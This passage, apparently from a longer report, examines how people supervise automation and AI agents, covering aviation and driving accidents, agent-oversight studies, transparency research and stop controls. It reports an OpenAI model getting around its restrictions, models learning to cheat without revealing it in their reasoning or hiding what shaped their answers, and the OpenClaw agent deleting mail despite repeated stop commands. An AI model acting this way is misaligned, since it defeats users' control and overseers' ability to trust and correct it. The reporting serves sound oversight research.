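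David Kaber, who worked on several of these experiments, has complained about such inconsistent results. Wickens, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably, so designers cannot deduce from experiments on simpler tasks how people will perform in a control room. They would rather base design principles on research in complex settings. Their objection is compatible with the laboratory results, but it limits how confidently a designer can apply them to a power station or to an agent with hundreds of tools.

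### Complacency and the Uber crash

A supervisor may also stop checking a machine because it has nearly always worked. Human-factors researchers call this *complacency*. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and attributed complacency mainly to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks will check less often on the one that seems to need no help.

Complacency gets worse when the machine's reliability is high and constant, because the supervisor has seen no recent failure that would prompt her to check, and when other work competes for her attention. The manager is therefore most likely to miss a wrong deletion on a day when she is busy with invoices, after the assistant has worked well for months. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that practice alone does not cure it.

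Driving research partly supports the point about competing work. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) found that situation awareness deteriorated when drivers of automated cars turned to other tasks. Drivers have more opportunity to do this in a highly automated car than with adaptive cruise control. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partial automation as mixed. Some studies found that drivers' workload was much the same as in manual driving, so automation does not affect every driver in the same way.

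In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at night, with one employee at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software repeatedly changed its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. It identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

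The supervisor was looking down at her phone until about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and for doing too little about complacency. The company had recently cut its crews from two people to one, and its managers rarely reviewed the recordings of supervisors' behaviour.

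An attentive supervisor could have braked long before the alert. But nobody can respond to a warning in 0.2 seconds, so the alert could not help a distracted supervisor. Bainbridge had written that failures which develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the system if such a response is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable.

### How many machines one person can supervise

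Machines that need only occasional attention allow one person to supervise several. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate the number from two times. *Neglect time*, NT, is how long a machine can run safely without attention. *Interaction time*, IT, is how long the person needs to get it ready for the next stretch alone. The number of machines she can handle is about:

(NT + IT) / IT

If each machine runs safely for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of attention, one person can supervise (9 + 3) / 3 = 4 machines. She spends three minutes on each in turn, and when she finishes with the fourth, the first has been running for nine minutes and needs attention again.

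This schedule leaves no time for switching. If she needs one minute to work out what a machine has been doing before she can help it, each visit takes four minutes and the number falls to (9 + 4) / 4 = 3.25, so she can handle three. If she needs two minutes, it falls to 2.8, so she can handle only two.

The schedule also assumes that the machines need her at regular intervals. If two need her at once, one has to wait. The table shows what happens if the time a machine runs alone and the length of a visit vary randomly around their averages of nine and three minutes. It uses a standard queueing formula and assumes that the times are exponentially distributed and that switching takes no time. A round is one stretch alone and one visit.

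| Machines | Rounds per hour if none waits | Rounds per hour with random timing | Average wait per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5.0 | None |
| 2 | 10 | 9.4 | 0.8 minutes |
| 3 | 15 | 13.1 | 1.8 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | 15.9 | 3.1 minutes |

With four machines, the person gets about 16 rounds an hour instead of 20. She is idle about a fifth of the time because sometimes no machine needs her and at other times several do. The fourth machine adds fewer than three rounds an hour, compared with five for the first.

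How much a delay matters depends on what the machine does while it waits. A programming agent that has stopped to ask a question loses only time, but a drone keeps flying after its neglect time has passed. A drone supervisor therefore needs enough spare time to attend to it, and should take on fewer machines than the formula allows.

The formula is least reliable when nobody knows the neglect time. The inbox assistant could work safely for an hour on newsletters but make a serious mistake within a minute of reaching the room bookings. A supervisor who relies on the average neglect time would step in too late.

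### How people supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is one of the largest studies of how people supervise agents in ordinary use. It draws on Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic could follow from start to finish, and on 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which other companies use to build products on its models. Anthropic could examine the API calls only individually, not as parts of whole sessions.

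The researchers measured how long Claude Code worked in each *turn*, from when it started until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

These long turns grew steadily longer, without jumps when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic concludes that better models were only part of the cause, and that users were also giving the agent harder work and trusting it more. It argues that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. But the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users had doubled and people had returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Duration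 is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same job sooner.

People changed how they supervised Claude Code as they gained experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that Claude Code never stopped to ask for permission. Among users with about 750 sessions, over 40% did. More experienced users also intervened more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions.

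Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when necessary. This is plausible because someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without stopping the run. But more interventions do not prove that experienced users watch more closely. They may take on harder tasks that need more correction, and people who found the agent frustrating may have given up before they reached 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* calls the rise in interventions small. Even at 9%, users let about ten of every 11 turns run without stepping in.

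The study also found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people intervened. The table gives common reasons why Claude stopped and why people intervened, from a sample of 500,000 interventions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people intervened | Share |
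|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To get test results or other evidence about a problem | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
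| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Programmers therefore had reasons other than catching a mistake for many of their interventions, such as having enough help already or changing their minds. The study had no count of the mistakes they missed, so it cannot show whether their supervision worked.

Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This fits with people intervening less because the agent needs less help, but Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they had succeeded.

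The API data cover a wider range of work, though almost half of the calls came from software engineering. People appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. 80% of calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. Claude also rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. Agents that watched an email inbox and alerted staff to urgent messages averaged 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while agents that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk.

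Claude produced the labels for these categories, scores and reasons. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying records, but they checked the labels against internal data where they could. In those checks, Claude was nearly always right when it labelled work as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled a person as involved when nobody was, so the 73% is probably too high. Claude also could not tell whether someone reviewed the work later, and it could not always distinguish real actions from tests. Anthropic treats the risk and autonomy scores as rough comparisons.

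Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has an interest in fewer approvals, but the evidence does show that many people stop approving each step when they can. It is still unclear whether the monitoring that replaces approval catches enough mistakes, particularly outside programming, where a person cannot simply run the result to see if it works.

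### Independent records of coding sessions

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish records of their work with coding agents. To compare their results with Anthropic's study, they measured turns and interventions only in the Claude Code sessions, about 69% of the collection.

| | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
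|---|---|---|
| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Median turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
| Turn at the 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes |
| Turns with an intervention | 5% to 9%, depending on experience | 4.5% |
| Who stopped the work more often | Claude | The user |

Both sources show mostly short turns with a few very long ones, but they differ on how often the agent stops to ask. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, far less often than they expected from Anthropic's report. Different definitions may explain some of the gap. Their example of a clarifying question uses Claude Code's special tool for asking, so their count may leave out questions that Claude wrote as ordinary text at the end of a turn. Anthropic's reasons for stopping also include waiting for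 test results and asking for passwords.

Users mostly corrected the agent after it finished. In about 46% of prompts, they pointed out a mistake, rejected the work or reported that it had failed. When interventions are included, users objected in about half of all prompts. A study that counted only interventions would miss most of this supervision. The 46% is approximate because a small language model labelled the prompts. On 100 examples that people had also labelled, the model correctly separated objections from other prompts 79% of the time.

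In the records, when a user stopped a turn, the agent had often just finished a plan and asked to start on it. This was the last action in 14.7% of those turns, but made up only 0.1% of all actions. People seem to find the end of a plan a natural moment to check, and stopping there is easy because the agent has not changed anything yet.

In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the user kept, which programmers call *vibe coding*. Users objected about as often in these sessions as in others, so they were not accepting everything. Even so, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of vibe-coded work, compared with 0.12 when people wrote all the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a third of the weaknesses were of one type. But users can object often and still miss problems they do not know how to look for,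 which is consistent with Bainbridge's argument.

These programmers were early users of a new recording tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own project. The collection also leaves out sessions whose work the user abandoned, so it probably makes agents look more successful than they are. *AI Agent Autonomy*, which presents separate company figures from jellyfishresearch, reports that more than 80% of long turns had little supervision. That would suggest people supervise agents least during their longest runs, but companies that sell software for measuring programmers' work have an interest in publishing such numbers.

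### Giving the watching to another machine

Nobody can watch a run that lasts for days, so developers have begun to use models as monitors. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) explains why the company did this for a model that works by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model sometimes kept trying after its environment had blocked an action, and found ways around its restrictions. Earlier tests had not revealed this behaviour, and OpenAI paused access to the model.

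Reviewing one action at a time was not enough, because actions that each look acceptable can together lead to a result nobody would approve. OpenAI therefore built a monitor that checks the whole run as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. If the monitor finds one, it can pause the run and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue. OpenAI also gave users better ways to inspect a run.

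The company had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it also trained the new model to remember them better. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.

OpenAI tested the safeguards by recreating a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new system caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and reported in July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

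This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI gave no detection rate, and the model did not necessarily attempt the same unwanted action when the company replayed a situation. OpenAI also tested the safeguards on the same failures that had prompted it to build them. New kinds of failure may be harder to catch, as they were for the original tests.

A monitor also needs to avoid too many false alarms. If two of 1,000 long runs go badly wrong, a monitor that catches both but wrongly pauses 2% of the others will send people about 22 alerts, about 20 of them false. Checking 22 runs is far easier than watching 1,000, but people may start to dismiss the alerts if so many are false. OpenAI made its first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary pauses.

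Responding to an alert also takes effort. If the monitor pauses a run after six hours, the user has to judge a situation she has not been following, and she may need to read back through much of the work first. Plant operators allowed themselves up to half an hour to catch up before a shift, but a user with ten other runs waiting may take only a few seconds before pressing "continue".

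## Showing users what the machine is doing and why

Someone who returns to a paused agent or takes over from a failing autopilot first has to find out what the machine has been doing. Woods and Sarter (1998) report in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that airline pilots asked what their cockpit automation was doing, why it had done something, what it would do next, and how it had got into its current mode. One pilot said that changes "can always sneak in unless you stare at it".

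### Automation surprises

An *automation surprise* happens when an automatic system does something its crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect (Sarter, Woods and Billings, *Automation surprises*, 1997). The crew already have a false idea of what the system is doing before they are surprised, perhaps because a pilot entered a wrong setting or the system changed its own behaviour in response to its sensors.

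Woods and Sarter found that crews seldom discovered the error from their displays. Usually they noticed the aircraft behaving oddly, for example flying past the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they might have little time to recover. Surprises were most likely when the system acted without an immediate instruction, its users didn't fully understand it, and it gave weak feedback. All three conditions applied on the night the inbox assistant deleted the room booking.

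Many surprises involve a *mode*, a setting that changes how a system responds to the same input. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is taken in another. Suppose the assistant has a draft mode, in which the "done" button saves a reply, and a send mode, in which the same button sends it. If the assistant switches itself to send mode after the manager has approved ten replies in a row, she may send a supplier a half-finished reply.

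Confusion about modes contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 at San Francisco in July 2013. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the Boeing 777 was too high as it approached the runway. The pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster, but the plane was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the autopilot started a climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

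This switched the autothrottle, which adjusts engine power to keep the plane at a chosen speed, to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. At 500 feet the plane was at the right speed for landing, 137 knots, but its engines were idling and it was still slowing down. By 90 feet it had slowed to 110 knots. The crew tried to abort the landing too late, and the plane hit a seawall. Three of the 291 passengers died.

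The pilot flying told investigators he had thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. With the autopilot off, the autothrottle resets and controls speed again if both pilots' flight directors, which display steering guidance, are off at the same time. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* explains that pilots sometimes did this as an informal practice, which the 777's manuals did not mention. On this approach the crew switched the flight directors but never had both off at once.

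The NTSB's probable causes included the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of the speed and their delay in aborting the landing. Contributing factors included fatigue, the complexity of the automatic systems, and inadequate descriptions of those systems in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training. A clearer warning about HOLD might have helped, but the crew also missed the falling speed shown on their instruments.

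### Mental models and feedback

A *mental model* is a person's working idea of how a system behaves. In the Asiana pilot's model, the autothrottle always controlled the speed. Norman (1989) argues in *The "Problem" of Automation* that people build such models from what the system shows them, what they see around them, and their instructions. Once they have given an automatic system a command, they can update the model only through feedback.

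Training can correct some errors, but Woods and Sarter found that it has limits. Training managers told them that pilots learned a set of basic modes in class and the rest while flying passengers. Airlines disagreed about which modes were basic, and modes with the same purpose had different names on different aircraft. The FAA standard recommends keeping the number of modes small and calls for an alert or a block when a mode could be unsafe.

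Norman thought poor feedback caused the accidents that many people in the 1980s blamed on too much automation. In one such accident in 1985, an outer engine on a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power, which pulled the plane to the right. The autopilot corrected for the pull until it could correct no further. The crew had no time to work out the cause before the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet. They recovered control, but the plane was badly damaged.

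Norman asks readers to imagine that the captain had given the controls to the first officer instead. To the captain, the flying is automatic either way. But a first officer who had to steer harder and harder against the pull would probably have mentioned it, and the crew would have started looking for the cause.

He supports this with a 1987 incident in which an autopilot was quietly correcting for a massive fuel leak. The second officer mentioned a fuel reading he did not understand, and the captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was away, the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the crew then discovered that the plane was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

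In a third case, a commuter plane crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, perhaps by a heart attack. The first officer said the plane was too low and got no reply, but this captain hardly ever replied to anyone. Norman uses the crash to show that people can lose track of a situation even without automation. It also shows that his imaginary first officer has to be talkative. In a United Airlines simulator study, captains pretended to become incapacitated during the approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

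The three incidents and the thought experiment show that a system can perform well and still leave its supervisor badly prepared, as Bainbridge had warned when she wrote about control systems that hide a fault. They cannot establish how many accidents better feedback would prevent.

More data does not necessarily help. Both autopilots were physically turning the control wheel, so in theory the crews could have seen the problem early. Woods and Sarter distinguish the *availability* of data, which only means that it is there, from its *observability*, which depends on how much work it takes a person to understand it. If the inbox assistant writes 2,000 lines in an activity log overnight, the deleted room booking is available to the manager. It becomes observable if the first thing she reads in the morning is that one of the deletions cancelled a room for eight people.

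They suggest that displays should emphasise changes, show what ought to happen next, and let people spot anything abnormal at a glance. The cockpit's moving map does this well because it shows where the plane is and where it is going. They criticise the short mode labels on the pilot's main display, which show the present setting but give little idea of what will follow. They expect minor changes to the labels to achieve very little.

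Deciding when a system should alert people is harder. Norman criticised cockpits in which every instrument had its own alarm, set to go off at a single threshold. Woods and Sarter add that such alarms often go off too early or too late. They prefer feedback that increases in stages as the automation has trouble or approaches its limits. An assistant could apply this by telling the manager when it is making more guesses than usual, before any guess turns out to be wrong. Norman admitted in 1989 that designers did not yet know how to make machines give feedback as naturally as a good colleague does.

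A display needs to be easy to read most of all in an emergency. As a situation gets worse, people need more information and have to talk to one another more, but have less attention to spare. Woods and Sarter call this the *escalation principle*. A screen that the manager can work out on a quiet morning may be useless when eight visitors are waiting in reception.

### A three-level model of transparency

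In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) tried to specify what an automatic agent should show its operator. They worked mostly at the US Army Research Laboratory, and their examples are robots and unmanned vehicles. Their model matches each of the three parts of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) with a kind of information. The table applies the model to the two calendar entries.

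| Level | What the agent shows | What the inbox assistant could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and proposed actions | It is removing duplicates and plans to delete the second entry for Tuesday |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the constraints it considered | The entries have the same title and time, and it has not compared the rooms |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | The deletion will release a room, and there may be a one-in-five chance that the entry is not a duplicate |

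Unlike levels of autonomy, these levels do not form an ordered scale. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, without the reasons. For the room booking, the most useful fact is that the assistant had not compared the rooms, which is at level 2. If the manager learned this, she would know exactly what to check.

Chen and colleagues wanted operators' trust in an agent to match its reliability, so they did not expect transparency always to increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, a transparent display should make people trust it less. Operators should accept correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. Chen and colleagues call accepting a wrong suggestion *misuse* and rejecting a correct one *disuse*.

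They expected transparency to increase workload because people have more to read. Designers could offset some of this by having the computer work out the likely outcomes and by using pictures instead of text. On a map of vehicles, for example, an icon's size could show how long the vehicle needs to reach its target, and its opacity could show what the vehicle can do.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested these expectations. Participants used a computer to direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup, and the participant decided what to do. Everyone completed three blocks of eight missions, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions at three levels of transparency.

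People made more accurate decisions when the agent was more transparent. They took no longer to respond and reported no higher workload, although the model's designers had feared they would. This may be because people who weren't shown the agent's reasons and predictions had to work them out for themselves. But the studies may have missed some extra workload, and they used short, simulated missions in which participants had nothing else to do. An operator following ten agents might find the same display tiring.

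Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) summarised their research programme in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*. They reported that people's performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, and that people found transparent agents more trustworthy. Under the 2014 model, the extra trust is good only if the agents deserved it. The people who designed that model also wrote this summary.

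Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed the wider literature in 2022 and reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. They found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance, without increasing mental workload. The experiments in this field differ in what they add to the display at each level of transparency, so they support transparency in general better than they support any particular display design.

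### Why, why not and what if

People ask for different kinds of explanation. The manager might ask why the assistant deleted an entry, why it kept another that she expected it to delete, or what it would do in a hypothetical case, such as a colleague's name appearing on both entries.

Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami compared such explanations in a 2009 controlled study with more than 200 people. Participants saw examples of what an automatic system did, with one type of explanation or none, and then took a test of how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had done something improved understanding and trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding than the "why" explanations, though participants still answered adequately.

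"Why not" is still a reasonable question. Someone who wonders why her email assistant left a newsletter in the inbox doesn't understand one specific decision, and a general account of its sorting rules may not explain it. In the experiment, people received explanations without having chosen the question. Unlike a language model, the system also followed a fixed list of rules, so it could report exactly which condition had led to a result.

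A "what if" question is useful before an action as well as after it. The FAA standard recommends that users be able to see the consequences of a decision in advance, whether they or the system made it. An assistant could, for example, show the calendar as it would look after the deletion.

### When explanations make people accept bad advice

An explanation can make advice more convincing without making it better. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether product reviews were positive or negative, or answer questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Explanations did not improve the results further, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

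As an invented example, suppose the assistant proposes 100 deletions, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, the manager accepts 70% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones, so she approves 14 wrong deletions. If explanations raise both rates to 85%, she approves 17 wrong deletions but also 12 more right ones, so her correct decisions rise from 62 to 71. A test that counted only correct decisions would make the explanations look helpful. But if a wrong deletion does much more harm than a leftover newsletter, she is probably worse off with them. A test should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately.

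Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In their view, people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the original task, people will follow the advice without checking. If the explanation makes checking much easier, they will catch more mistakes.

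In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people rely less on the AI's wrong answers when the mazes were hard enough that checking an explanation saved considerable effort. The difficulty of using the explanation and the payment for a right answer also affected how much people relied on wrong answers.

The two sets of results are compatible. A route drawn on a maze is quick to check, because anyone can see where it crosses a wall. A list of words that supposedly make a review positive is much harder to check, because the reader still has to read the review and judge it. The maze is an unusually favourable case, however, since few office decisions have answers that are so easy to check.

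When the assistant proposes deleting one of the two calendar entries, the explanation "this appears to be a duplicate" gives the manager a reason but nothing to check. If the assistant instead showed the entries side by side and highlighted the fields that differ, she would see two room names and could reject the deletion without judging whether the assistant's reasoning sounded sensible.

### Previews, logs and summaries for AI agents

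AI agents give users several kinds of information about a run, which become available at different times and can fail in different ways.

| What the user sees | When | What it helps her find out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Before the work starts | What the agent intends to do | It can sound sensible and still be wrong |
| Preview of effects | Before an action | What the action will change | It may miss effects outside the program |
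| File difference | Before or after an edit | Which lines the agent added and removed | It shows nothing about actions that leave files unchanged |
| Action log | During and after the run | What the agent did, in order | It is often too long to read |
| Summary | After the run | What the agent achieved | It can leave out or misdescribe something important |

A preview needs to describe an action in terms of what its user would lose. Some approval prompts give too little information for a sensible decision, as the reports of mishandled files showed. The inbox assistant's request to delete the calendar entry might look like this:

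`delete_event(id="evt_4471", notify=false)`

The manager cannot tell from this which entry it refers to, let alone that eight people depend on it. The same request could appear as follows:

> Delete "Supplier visit", Tuesday at 10:00, Room 2, booked by Daniel for eight visitors. This will release Room 2 for others to book. You can restore the calendar entry for 30 days, but you may not get the room back. Daniel will not receive a notice.

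The second version is longer but easier to check. It also separates the entry, which she can restore, from the room, which she may lose. A single label such as "reversible" would have hidden that difference.

The harness should build this description from the calendar's data. If the model wrote the description, it might repeat its mistake and call the booking "a duplicate entry", leaving the manager with no independent information to check that conclusion against. The model could still give its reason for the deletion separately, labeled as its own account.

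A plan, like other explanations, can look plausible and still be wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using AI agents for six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight and making a credit-card payment. Each agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents worked well when the plan was good and people stepped in as needed while it was carried out. But people easily trusted a bad plan too much when it looked plausible. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions, but that doesn't show that the plans they reject are the bad ones.

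Logs have the opposite problem, since they contain the facts but make them hard to find. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), Will Epperson and colleagues interviewed five developers of AI agents, who had trouble finding where long exchanges between agents had gone wrong. The researchers built AGDebugger, which adds a visual overview of the whole history and lets the developer go back to an earlier message and change it. The 14 participants in a user study particularly valued the ability to go back. This is useful evidence about specialists looking for a fault they already know exists, but an ordinary user first has to notice that there is one.

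The Sidecar chat lists decisions that an agent made without instructions, which users are least likely to know about. For example, it would put "treated two entries with the same title as duplicates" near the top of the manager's list. The chat added to users' mental workload, unlike the extra information in Mercado and colleagues' experiment.

A log is useful only if the data behind it is good. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs on shared machines. An agent that reads only the text in its terminal may miss what is happening to a job elsewhere. In Studio, a separate read-only program follows the records of the job scheduler and the workflow database and turns them into a stream of events. The scientist's screen and the agent both use this stream, so the scientist and the agent have the same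 information about what is running and what has failed.

Studio also runs every job under the identity of the user whose agent submitted it, so the computing centre can trace each action to a person and limit it to what that person may do. The manager's log would also need to record whether she or her assistant made each calendar change, because her colleagues could not tell from her name alone. Thareja and colleagues tested Studio with case studies, including one in which a telescope-image job ran without errors after two failed attempts. They did not measure how much effort Studio saves or whether it helps people understand the agents better.

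The log should also include actions the assistant could not take. Wang and colleagues point out in their review of agent products that an automatic safety check is hard to trust if users never see it work. When it blocks something harmless without explanation, they cannot tell what went wrong. A short entry, such as "blocked: sending the staff list to an outside address", would show the manager that a check exists and what the assistant tried to do.

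### Whether an agent's stated reasons are true

The harness writes an agent's action log as it runs each tool call, so the log can show that the agent deleted entry 4471 at 2:14 a.m. The model writes the agent's explanation the same way it writes everything else, and that explanation may be an accurate account of what led to the deletion or only a plausible reason for it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often, even when it was wrong, and gave reasons to support it. Their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. On some tests, this and similar tricks lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points.

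Later models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question twice, once with a hint at the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

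These were early reasoning models, and the percentages do not carry over directly to models in use in late 2026. The models could also use the hints easily without writing out any reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that this matters a great deal, because when a task is so hard that a model has to work through it in writing, the text is part of how it reaches the answer. In their tests, models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks unless they had considerable help.

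In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught far more cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning as well as its actions. But when the researchers penalised the programming model for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that trains its agent to give reassuring explanations could therefore make those explanations less informative.

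A user can still learn from an agent's stated reasons, particularly when they reflect badly on the agent. If the assistant writes that it was unsure about the second booking, the manager should check that booking, but she learns very little if it writes that the entry was certainly a duplicate.

Users can partly check the assistant's reasons against the log. If the log shows that the assistant never retrieved the room names, any claim that it compared the rooms must be false. If the assistant did retrieve them, the claim may be true, but the log cannot show that the names affected the decision.

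To find that out, someone would have to change the facts and run the decision again, as the researchers did with their hints. A developer could copy the calendar, give both entries the same room, and see whether the assistant's choice changes. A model's answer can vary between runs, so each version needs several. If the assistant deletes the second entry equally often in both versions, the room probably played no part in its decision, whatever reason it gave the manager.

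## Stopping, correcting and undoing

When the office manager sees her inbox assistant doing something wrong, she can pause it, stop it, correct it, take over the work, or undo what it has done. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code intervened in fewer than one turn in ten, so people may get little practice with these controls before they urgently need one.

Stopping, correcting and undoing work only if the person notices the problem in time, her command reaches the machine, and the work is in a state that someone can restore or continue from.

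| Control | She has to notice | The command has to | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Before the next harmful action | Hold all further tool calls | The agent must be able to continue from the same point |
| Stop | Before the next harmful action | End the run, including any helpers or scheduled jobs it started | Someone must be able to use or repair the half-finished work |
| Correct | Before many later steps depend on the mistake | Reach the model before it chooses its next action | The agent must be able to revise what it has already done |
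| Take over | While she still has time to do the job | Keep the agent away from the same items | She must be able to tell what is finished |
| Roll back | Before the saved copy expires | Restore the data as well as ending the run | An earlier version must exist |

Stopping an assistant immediately can do more harm than letting it finish the current change. Suppose the assistant moves a meeting by deleting the old calendar entry and then creating a new one. If the manager stops it between the two steps, the meeting disappears from the calendar. A pause that takes effect after the current change would avoid this, but it would be the wrong choice if the assistant were deleting 400 messages. A harness can offer both, with the immediate stop for emergencies.

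### A researcher's deleted mail

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw began deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenClaw, an open-source program, ran on her Mac mini and took messages from her phone. Yue described the incident in posts on X quoted by Willison (2026). She had told the agent to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to".

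According to Willison's description, her screenshot shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. "I had to RUN to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb," she wrote. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the deletions ended only when she killed all the agent's processes on that computer.

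Yue blamed *compaction*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches the limit, the harness replaces earlier text with a shorter version. She had used the same instruction for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the shortened text no longer contained her instruction.

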